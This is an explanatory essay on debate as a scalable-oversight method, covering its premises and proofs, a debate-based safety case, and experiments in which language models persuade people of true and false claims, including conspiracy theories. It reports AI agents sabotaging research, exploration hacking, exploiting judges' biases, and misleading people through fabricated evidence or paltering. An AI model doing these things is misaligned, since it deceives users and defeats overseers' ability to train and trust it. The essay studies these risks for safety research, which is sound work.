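# What AI persuasion toward falsehood implies for oversight by debate

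## How debate is meant to let a weak judge oversee a stronger AI

In AI safety research, debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and the one the judge picks earns the reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced the idea. Researchers have since tested parts of it with human debaters, with language models and, more recently, in training runs.

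The proposal responds to a weakness in training on human approval, which rewards outputs that look right to the rater whether or not they are right. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a system's outputs, developers fit a second model to predict those judgments, and the system learns to produce whatever the second model scores highly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which researchers wanted a robot to grasp an object, and raters saw only video of its attempts. The robot learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters estimate depth.

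A much larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably pushed the model towards agreeable answers. The update had looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in trials with a small number of users.

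In both cases somebody could see the error once they looked in the right place. The harder case is an answer whose error the judge could not find even with time and good will. Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker overseer supervise an AI system whose work it could not check unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described the problem as a shortage of time. Ideally, a cleaning robot would be rewarded according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but in practice the reward has to depend on whether there is visible dirt on the floor. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) emphasize ability instead. They want supervision that stays reliable when the model knows things its overseers do not, or is trying to mislead them.

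Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by considering progressively harder tasks. People can demonstrate some tasks, and a system can imitate them. People can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For still harder tasks, people can't recognise a good answer because the flaws in a bad one are too subtle. A second AI system could then point out a flaw, but the alleged flaw may be spurious or too hard to assess. There must therefore be a way to answer the criticism, and to answer that reply in turn. A debate continues this exchange until the judge has enough to decide.

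### One debate, from question to reward

Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss.

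Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought of this and now favors Alaska. Bob points out that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that would change the judge's mind again, she resigns and Bob wins.

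The verdict then becomes a number, say +1 for Bob and −1 for Alice, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the debaters to make moves that led to a win more likely. After many games, Alice should stop opening with Alaska when Bali has a good defence. In practice, one model often plays both Alice and Bob. This technique, called self-play, is behind the strongest Go and chess programs, and it means that each side's opponent improves as fast as it does.

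The judge in this story never sees a full comparison of the two places, including their beaches and February temperatures. The debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons it loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by suddenly switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, yet one game between two strong players is evidence about the whole tree, and a novice can count the score at the end. Similarly, a single line of argument is evidence about the rest to the extent that each debater picks the strongest reply it has, which training should teach it to do.

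Each debater picks its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The hope that both will learn to pick true answers depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### Training, and tests without training

In the 2018 proposal, debates are part of training. When a person later asks a difficult question, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, because the threat of an opponent during training has already shaped how it answers.

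Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. The Google DeepMind report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same problem in AI oversight generally. Having people review every action would cost too much, so developers use cheaper AI judges, which will typically be weaker than the systems they oversee. This is one reason so many debate experiments use a small language model as the judge.

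Most of those experiments involve no training. Researchers prompt existing models to argue, show the transcript to a judge, and count how often the judge is right. Bowman and colleagues note that prompting can approximate debate, but that the full method needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters' training against the judge has converged, and they treat debates between untrained debaters as a proxy for that. Such a test can show whether the arguments of today's models help a given judge, but not what the same models would do after long training that rewarded only winning over that judge.

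Some studies have partly implemented what the 2018 paper proposed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and used a second model to select the most persuasive. This procedure, called best-of-N sampling, doesn't change the model that writes the arguments, so it can only find arguments the model was already fairly likely to produce. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models through debate, which is much closer to the 2018 proposal.

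### Consultancy, the comparison without an opponent

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, which removes the opponent from debate to show what the opponent contributes. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge may ask questions before choosing. A coin flip decides which answer the consultant defends, so it defends the false one half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limit, which kept the amount of argument per round the same as in a debate.

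They describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, a non-expert relies on a single expert whose claims they cannot verify, with nobody else to object. An RLHF-trained model learns to make false claims where those happen to earn approval, whereas the consultant argues for them on purpose. An ordinary model may also be right well over half the time.

That coin flip makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat. A judge who sides with the consultant nine times in ten, whatever the answer, is right in 90% of the cases where the consultant defends the truth and in 10% of the others. That averages to 50%, no better than guessing. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and they also compare debate with a judge who answers the question alone.

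Fabien Roger's essay *Open consultancy* argued that RLHF looks more like a consultant who chooses its own side and is rewarded for being convincing. Where the true answer is easier to argue for, training would push even a scheming model towards it, and the judge could then follow the model's choice. A commenter replied that this assumes too much, because a non-expert who hears no objections might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and, on another day, an equally plausible one that it is irrational. In the commenter's view, the judge is forced to choose only when the two arguments are put directly against each other.

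It seems best to use both versions of consultancy, because they measure different things. Consultancy with assigned answers tests how well a judge withstands deliberate argument for a falsehood. Open consultancy measures how readily the judge would let through the mistakes of a system that is usually right, which is closer to the everyday risk in approval-based training.

### Hidden stories and visible solutions

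In a debate experiment, the researchers must know the right answer so they can score the judge, but the judge must be unable to work it out alone. Bowman and colleagues, building on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, call the general solution sandwiching. Non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and the researchers then check the outcome with experts or an answer key.

The most common way to give debaters an advantage over the judge uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts. The debate studies draw on its science-fiction stories, which are several thousand words long. Researchers keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign one to each debater. Only the debaters can read the story, and because it is fiction, general knowledge is little help to the judge. This information asymmetry goes back to the 2018 paper, where Irving and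 colleagues proposed replacing "thinks better" with "knows more" because no AI system of the time could out-argue a person.

The judge gets arguments and short quotations from the story. In Khan and colleagues' version, debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A tool checked each quotation against the story and marked whether it was genuine, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, but deducted a little from the judge's score for every extra round. Their debaters could together reveal about 1.8% of an average story per round.

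The design gives a clean test but is less realistic, because one debater must argue for a falsehood, which the original game does not require. Irving and colleagues did the same in their first experiments, reasoning that if an honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy and training would find it. The more serious limitation is that a judge who lacks a text differs from one who cannot follow the reasoning. Verified quotations can help the first judge but do little for the second. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) kept the assigned answers but hid nothing from the judges. Instead, they had a strong model debate unfamiliar scientific topics before non-experts and weaker models.

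The other common setup is the proposer-critic debate, usually about mathematics or code. A proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and the judge, who sees the problem and their full exchange, decides whether the solution is correct. In the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues, one model played both roles, and a smaller model, which stayed fixed, judged each exchange eight times. The proposer's reward r was the share of those votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r. Six votes out of eight would give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had an answer key but used it only for measurement, because there would be none in the situations debate is meant for.

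Here the proposer is free to look for the truth, but the critic earns more whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, so the critic is the dishonest side whenever the proposer is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoided this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by letting the critic agree with the proposer. They did not train their debaters, so their results show how good the judge's verdicts were, but not how a critic would behave once it had learned to win.

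### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge reaches the right verdict. It is the main result in the QuALITY experiments, and the only accuracy to report, because the debaters do not choose their answers. Proposer accuracy is the share of problems that the proposer solves correctly. It exists only where a system produces its own answer, and it is the accuracy that matters after training, when the system answers without a debate.

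High accuracy alone may not show that a judge can catch errors. If a proposer solves 90 problems out of 100 and the judge approves every solution, the judge is 90% accurate but has caught no errors. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores. This judge would get about 0.47 out of 1. Kenton and colleagues, in the training study, use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is near 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 when they match it perfectly.

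The two accuracies can also move in opposite directions. A critic that learns to win with spurious objections makes the judge less accurate, but the proposer may still benefit from solving more problems, since a correct solution remains somewhat easier to defend. Proposer accuracy can also be misleading in mathematics, where researchers usually check only the final answer and so count a lucky result from bad reasoning as a success. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that experiments up to then had produced more accurate supervisors, while the aim was more accurate models.

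In debate, the judge rules on arguments about the work instead of checking the work directly, so the method depends on true answers winning more often than false ones. If AI systems can persuade people of falsehoods, judges will sometimes rule for a false answer, and training will reinforce it unless the opponent's reply reliably undoes the persuasion.

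## What debate assumes about truth and falsehood

The central claim of Irving and colleagues is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that only experiment can show whether this holds in a particular setting. If it does, they hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. They also hope that self-play would find something close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without any safety method.

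One reason to believe the premise is that a lie has to fit the facts around it. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If the honest side points out the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but then there should be more green above or below it. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult, provided the players knew how to play. A second reason, given by Heckett and Conitzer (2025) in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, is that the correct side will generally have more and better arguments. For instance, an economist with many historical examples has more ways to respond than one with few.

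### Five claims inside the premise

The premise consists of several claims, which are easiest to see in a case where debate works, such as Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and because her two counts must add up to seven, at least one of them is wrong. She says four below 8, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Her opponent, Bob, picks the upper half, Alice splits it again, and they go on until she has to claim that a single number, say 9, is prime. The judge only has to do a few additions and check one number. Even a range of a million numbers needs only about 20 halvings.

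Bob wins because five things are true of this game:

1. **A flaw exists.** Any case for a false answer contains a false step, or leaves out something that would change the verdict. Here a wrong total forces a wrong part.
2. **The honest side can find it.** Bob knows which half is wrong.
3. **It can be stated within the judge's limits.** Bob only has to say "upper" or "lower" a few times.
4. **The judge recognises it.** The judge can tell that 9 is not prime, and knows that this settles the matter.
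5. **Training reaches this play.** Bob has learned to look for the wrong half, and Alice, after losing often enough, will learn to give the right total.

Debate assumes that a debater can find an error, that the error can be refuted briefly, and that the judge will accept a sound refutation. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. A long proof may contain an error that neither debater can locate, a problem researchers call an obfuscated argument. A misleading statistic may take one sentence to state and several pages to correct. Judges may also reject a sound refutation because they already believe the false answer. Irving and colleagues discuss this tendency, known as belief bias, and suggest using several judges, choosing judges who are less prone to it, or training judges.

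They are also unsure how far a judge can follow a dispute about unfamiliar concepts. Someone who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, can still see that a conclusion follows from three premises both debaters accept. But a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. They also describe a possible cycle in training in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and beats the other.

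### What the complexity proof establishes

The main theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. They then ask which problems this judge could settle with help.

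With a single adviser, the judge can solve problems in the class NP, where a "yes" comes with evidence that the judge can check quickly. For example, filling in a very large sudoku may take impractically long, but the judge can easily check a completed grid supplied by the adviser.

With two debaters, the answer is PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns. A "yes" answer generally has no short proof, because a full winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. PSPACE contains all of NP, and complexity theorists believe it is much larger.

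The proof treats a debate as a formula. Let q be the question and H the judge. A single adviser can convince the judge if there is a statement x that makes H accept, written ∃x H(q, x). Adding an opponent gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that there is a statement x such that H still accepts after every possible reply y. Alice wins by saying x if this formula is true, and Bob has a winning reply to anything she says if it is false. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form with a polynomial number of turns, so for any such problem there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer.

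This establishes two of the five claims. When the answer is false, the formula guarantees that a winning reply exists, and the debate is short enough for the judge to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that the judge can read even less. In their method, one debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. For an input of a million bits, the judge needs to read only about 20 bits. However, this only reduces how much the judge has to read, and a short step helps little if the judge can't understand it.

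The proof takes the other three claims for granted. It gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so the honest side can always find the flaw. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) call finding the flaw a serious obstacle for real debaters, because it can take far more computation than producing the subclaims did. Bob, for example, has to be able to count primes himself. The proof also assumes that the judge never misjudges the final step. The theorem even lets us choose the judge to suit the problem, whereas a real judge has their own habits and blind spots. Finally, the proof assumes optimal play, which training is supposed to produce.

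Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. But the result shows that a judge can, in principle, supervise answers it could not check alone.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment using MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels in their strokes. It was right 59.4% of the time when given six such pixels and 48.2% of the time when given four.

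In the debates, two players saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen six, or four in the other version. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits looked more likely. Neither player could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest player could choose misleading ones. The players were untrained search programs that tested 10,000 continuations on the judge before each move. For each image, the dishonest player could try all nine wrong digits, and it won if any of them succeeded.

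The honest side won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Much of this success depended on making the liar name its digit in advance. Without that requirement, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, and the honest side's share fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the honest side also moved first, its share with four pixels was 51.0%, hardly better than with random pixels.

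It was particularly easy for the dishonest player to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only pixels from the strokes. To refute the claim that a digit was an 8, the honest player needed to show an empty space where an 8 would have a line, which the rules did not allow.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it involved no language and no human judges. But it showed that an honest debater can keep an advantage even when the liar can test every move on the judge beforehand.

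### A model in which the truth can lose

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a general mathematical model. A world is a list of facts, called features, and the answer to the question depends on them. The answer is a number from 0 (a definite no) to 1 (a definite yes). Both debaters know every feature. They give their answers and then take turns revealing one feature each, for N rounds. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features, reasoning that an opponent would point them out and the judge could check.

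The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model is much better than a real one, because it starts with the correct probability for every possible world and updates correctly on each fact. But it can take in only 2N facts, and it treats them as if they had come up by chance, though the debaters chose them. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the best play by both sides always leads to the right answer.

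If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With N + 1 features, this is no longer guaranteed. The winning answer can be as wrong as possible, and for some questions a debater's best strategy is to answer 1/2 regardless of the truth.

The true answer can lose a debate when there are too few rounds to show all the evidence for it. In a small example, two sides debate whether all four seals on a machine are intact. They are, but the judge starts by giving each seal an even chance, independently of the others. In two rounds, the honest side shows the judge two intact seals, while the dishonest side reveals irrelevant facts. The judge now puts the chance that the other two are also intact at ½ × ½ = ¼, which is closer to "no" than to "yes", so the false answer wins. Four rounds would have let the honest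 side show every seal. If one seal had been broken, the honest side would have needed to show only that one, so the two-round format favours "no" whichever answer is true.

Neither side said anything false in this debate, and the honest side knew what the judge needed to see. It lost because the proof did not fit within the limit and because the judge drew no conclusion from what the other side left out. The judge could have inferred that there was no broken seal because the dishonest side never showed one. The cat-and-dog game relies on this kind of inference. A debater who could disprove a claim by revealing a pixel, and doesn't, has in effect conceded it. Short debates therefore seem to need a judge who treats silence as a concession, and an opponent good enough to find a rebuttal if one exists.

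Other questions make the judge's opinion unstable. If the question is whether an odd number of seals are intact, the judge's estimate stays at one half until the judge has seen the last seal. If the judge instead expects intact seals to be rare, each new fact makes it confident in the opposite answer, so the last speaker wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order of speakers as a check. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

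They also studied questions where each fact is an independent piece of evidence and the judge can add up the strengths. Suppose one side has ten facts of strength 1 and the other has two facts of strength 3. All the evidence together favours the first side by 10 to 6, but after two rounds, when each side has shown its two strongest facts, the second side leads by 6 to 2. Heckett and Conitzer expect the side that is right to have more arguments, but that helps only if there is time to present them.

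### Where a safety case depends on the premise

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate. Most of the work took place at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

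The developer would need to defend four claims: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible, that an agent that plays this well answers correctly in all but a small fraction of cases, that continued training keeps the error rate low once the agent is in use, and that a few errors could not cause a disaster in the setting where it works. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers.

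The step from good play to correct answers depends on the premise about truth. Buhl and colleagues defend that step by imagining a process, M, that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess the end of every line of argument. Running M is infeasible, so the developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same results as M, and then that M's results are mostly true.

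The main threat to the match with M is an obfuscated argument, and the sketch relies on a newer set of rules, prover-estimator debate, to deal with it. One debater breaks its case into subclaims and the other gives each a probability, so the second can express doubt without locating the error. But a correct argument then has to be stable, meaning that small changes in those probabilities must not overturn it. In an example from Li and colleagues, a conclusion that needs the support of most papers in a field can survive a few mistakes if two-thirds of the papers support it, but one mistake is enough to overturn it if only 50 out of 99 do. The proof for these rules appeared after the safety case, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), and a 2026 revision corrected an error in its main theorem.

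Whether M finds the truth is a separate question. Buhl and colleagues list several defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the argument. One is that some truths can't be argued for step by step. For example, an experienced researcher may correctly judge from past projects which new one is promising, but be unable to explain the judgment as a chain of reasons. In such cases, debate might not reach the right answer.

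They are more worried that some false claims can be compellingly defended. Their example is a debater who defines the same term differently in different subclaims. For instance, an agent might argue that a training method is safe because it makes models reliable, and reliable models don't cause accidents. "Reliable" could mean passing a set of tests in the first subclaim and never failing in the second. A judge who saw only one of the subclaims might accept it. The flaw is in how they connect, so even M, which checks every line of argument to the end, could miss it. Some debate rules penalize this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not. Buhl and colleagues hope that later versions can combine the two approaches.

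Other defeaters concern the human judges. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones would teach the agent to exploit them. Developers could measure such errors in mathematics, where they know the answers, but the results might not carry over to questions whose answers they don't know. They could also test for known biases and miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest things to secure. UK AISI's alignment team adds in its research agenda that there may be reliable ways to "jailbreak" human judges, as there are for AI models.

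Training could also fail to find the best play. Knowledge a system has picked up from experience might take a huge argument to spell out, which would make learning too slow. An agent might also avoid trying certain winning moves so that training does not reinforce them, a problem known as exploration hacking. If it held back a good refutation, a lie would win even though the agent could have found the flaw and the judge would have understood it. Buhl and colleagues have no reliable way to rule this out yet, and conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques."

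### Honest models and gullible people

Truth advantage is the true side's chance of convincing the judge minus the false side's, other things equal. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a related measure, the agent score difference, which captures how far an oversight method favours truth-telling over deception. Truth advantage is different from a preference for honesty among AI systems or a general resistance to deception among people.

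Debate should make honesty the winning strategy even for a system that cares only about winning. A model's preference for honesty is therefore no evidence that debate does this. The preference could also make test results look better than they should, if the model assigned to lie argues less persuasively than it could. Irving and colleagues wanted to assign one player to lie in experiments with people partly because people may be inclined to tell the truth in ways that AI systems are not.

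A system can also defend a false answer that it sincerely believes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined what difference belief makes. They put moral dilemmas and other contested questions to four language models, and treated an answer as a belief if a model kept to it when asked repeatedly and in different words. This left 145 questions. They then described to the models a judge who would disagree with them, and let them choose a side. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely changed sides without a description of the judge.

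All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues take the persuasion result as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That seems too strong, because the questions had no correct answers. If belief makes a debater more convincing, it should help a mistaken debater as much as a correct one. The judge was also a language model, and in 78% to 86% of verdicts, depending on the format, it chose the same side of a question whoever was arguing. It may simply have shared many of the debaters' views.

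Resistance to deception concerns only how a person responds to falsehoods, while truth advantage compares their response to falsehoods with their response to truths. A judge who rejects nine out of ten unfamiliar claims, regardless of whether they are true, is hard to fool but gives the truth no advantage. Another judge might believe most false claims after hearing only one side, but side with the truth most of the time after hearing a reply. The second judge would be much more useful in a debate. Evidence that an AI system can talk people into false beliefs when nobody answers it therefore doesn't refute the premise that truth has an advantage in debate, but it does indicate how much the opponent's reply would have to undo.

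## What experiments on one-sided persuasion show

One-sided persuasion is an attempt to change someone's belief with no opponent to reply. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement, letting them talk to a persuader for a few minutes, and then asking again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this method in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* to compare AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the British policy questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses. They shifted listeners' agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

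The debaters and the models each talked alone to a different listener, so they never argued against each other. Policy questions also have no known correct answers, so the result shows that AI persuades well, but not whether it persuades better when it is right. To find that out, researchers need to use claims they know to be true or false and randomly assign the persuader to the true or the false side.

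### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested one-sided persuasion in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part, so belief had room to rise or fall. A language model then argued either for the theory or against it. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so a model that argued against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

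In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could easily be chance. The standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this version in both directions and promoted conspiracies just as readily. The fourth experiment used newer models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI, and those from Anthropic, Google and xAI moved people even further.

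| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, participants also thought more highly of the model when it promoted the conspiracy. In the first, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against the conspiracy, and said it told them more that was new to them. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the case for the conspiracy and 0.37 after the case against. Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting model seemed friendlier because it was agreeing with participants, who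 had picked theories they found partly credible. The differences are small, but using these approval ratings as a training reward would have slightly favoured the model that misled people.

The averages don't show one advantage for the truth, which is that it produced more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a conspiracy theory persuaded many people that it might be true, while arguing against one led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. The fourth experiment found the same pattern.

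It also found that arguing against a conspiracy changed what people were willing to say in public much more than arguing for it did. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against, the share who would post in support of the conspiracy fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that share rose by no more than 8.8 points with any model. People seem to be more careful about what they endorse publicly than about what they believe. A debate judge also has to commit to a verdict, but one that only the researchers see puts the judge's reputation at less risk than a public post would.

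The false beliefs were easy to undo. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy read a notice that the AI might have given them false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o instructed to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before they heard the case.

### Accuracy rules and refusals

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments". This cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, but made little difference to the effect of arguing against one. The effect of arguing for a conspiracy shrank partly because the model failed to do so in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the conspiracy, and in these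 conversations belief fell by 14.4 points.

When the model followed the instruction, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It made few false claims but misled people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is known as paltering. Among the newer models, more lying did not necessarily bring more persuasion either. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most, although only 41% of its claims for the conspiracies were false, compared with 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. A rule that debaters must be truthful would therefore probably weaken the dishonest side but not stop it from misleading people.

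GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from the other models. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5%, and refused in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. This is good news for the public, but it doesn't show that people would have resisted a false case if GPT-5.2 had made one.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

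In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on ordinary quiz questions. These avoid a problem with conspiracy theories, where the false side always has the more exciting story. Their first experiment had 1,242 participants. Some answered ten questions alone, each with two possible answers, on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Others did so while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly told to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

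People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had weaker effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

Claude shifted quiz takers' accuracy slightly more when its answer was wrong than when it was right. Without Claude, they were right 70.2% of the time. Their accuracy rose 12.2 points when Claude's answer was right and fell 15.1 points when it was wrong. They chose Claude's answer far more often when it was right (89% of the time) than when it was wrong (46%), but that comparison is less fair because most of them would have chosen the right answer anyway.

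That comparison isn't quite fair either, because accuracy has less room to rise above 70% than to fall below it. Log-odds allow for this. If an answer has probability p, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 1.4, and 20% becomes about −1.4. On this scale, Claude raised accuracy by 0.69 when it told the truth and lowered it by 0.65 when it deceived. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that Claude was about equally persuasive in both cases.

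A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracies. People answered 75.3% of the questions correctly on their own, 83.6% when the model argued for the correct answer, and 57.8% when it argued for an incorrect one. In log-odds, accuracy rose by 0.51 and fell by 0.80, so in this experiment the model had a larger effect when it argued for falsehoods.

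With each further question, quiz takers followed Claude's wrong answers about 1.6 percentage points less often, while their response to its right answers did not change significantly. Some had evidently noticed that Claude was wrong. After staying at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it, quiz takers followed its advice on 60.5% of questions, down from 72.6% before.

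### What the listener already knows

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by measuring how sure people were beforehand. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

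People who were unsure were easy to persuade in either direction. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question on which participants' confidence averaged only 21%. GPT-4.5 persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 82% when it argued for the false one, again too small a difference to mean much.

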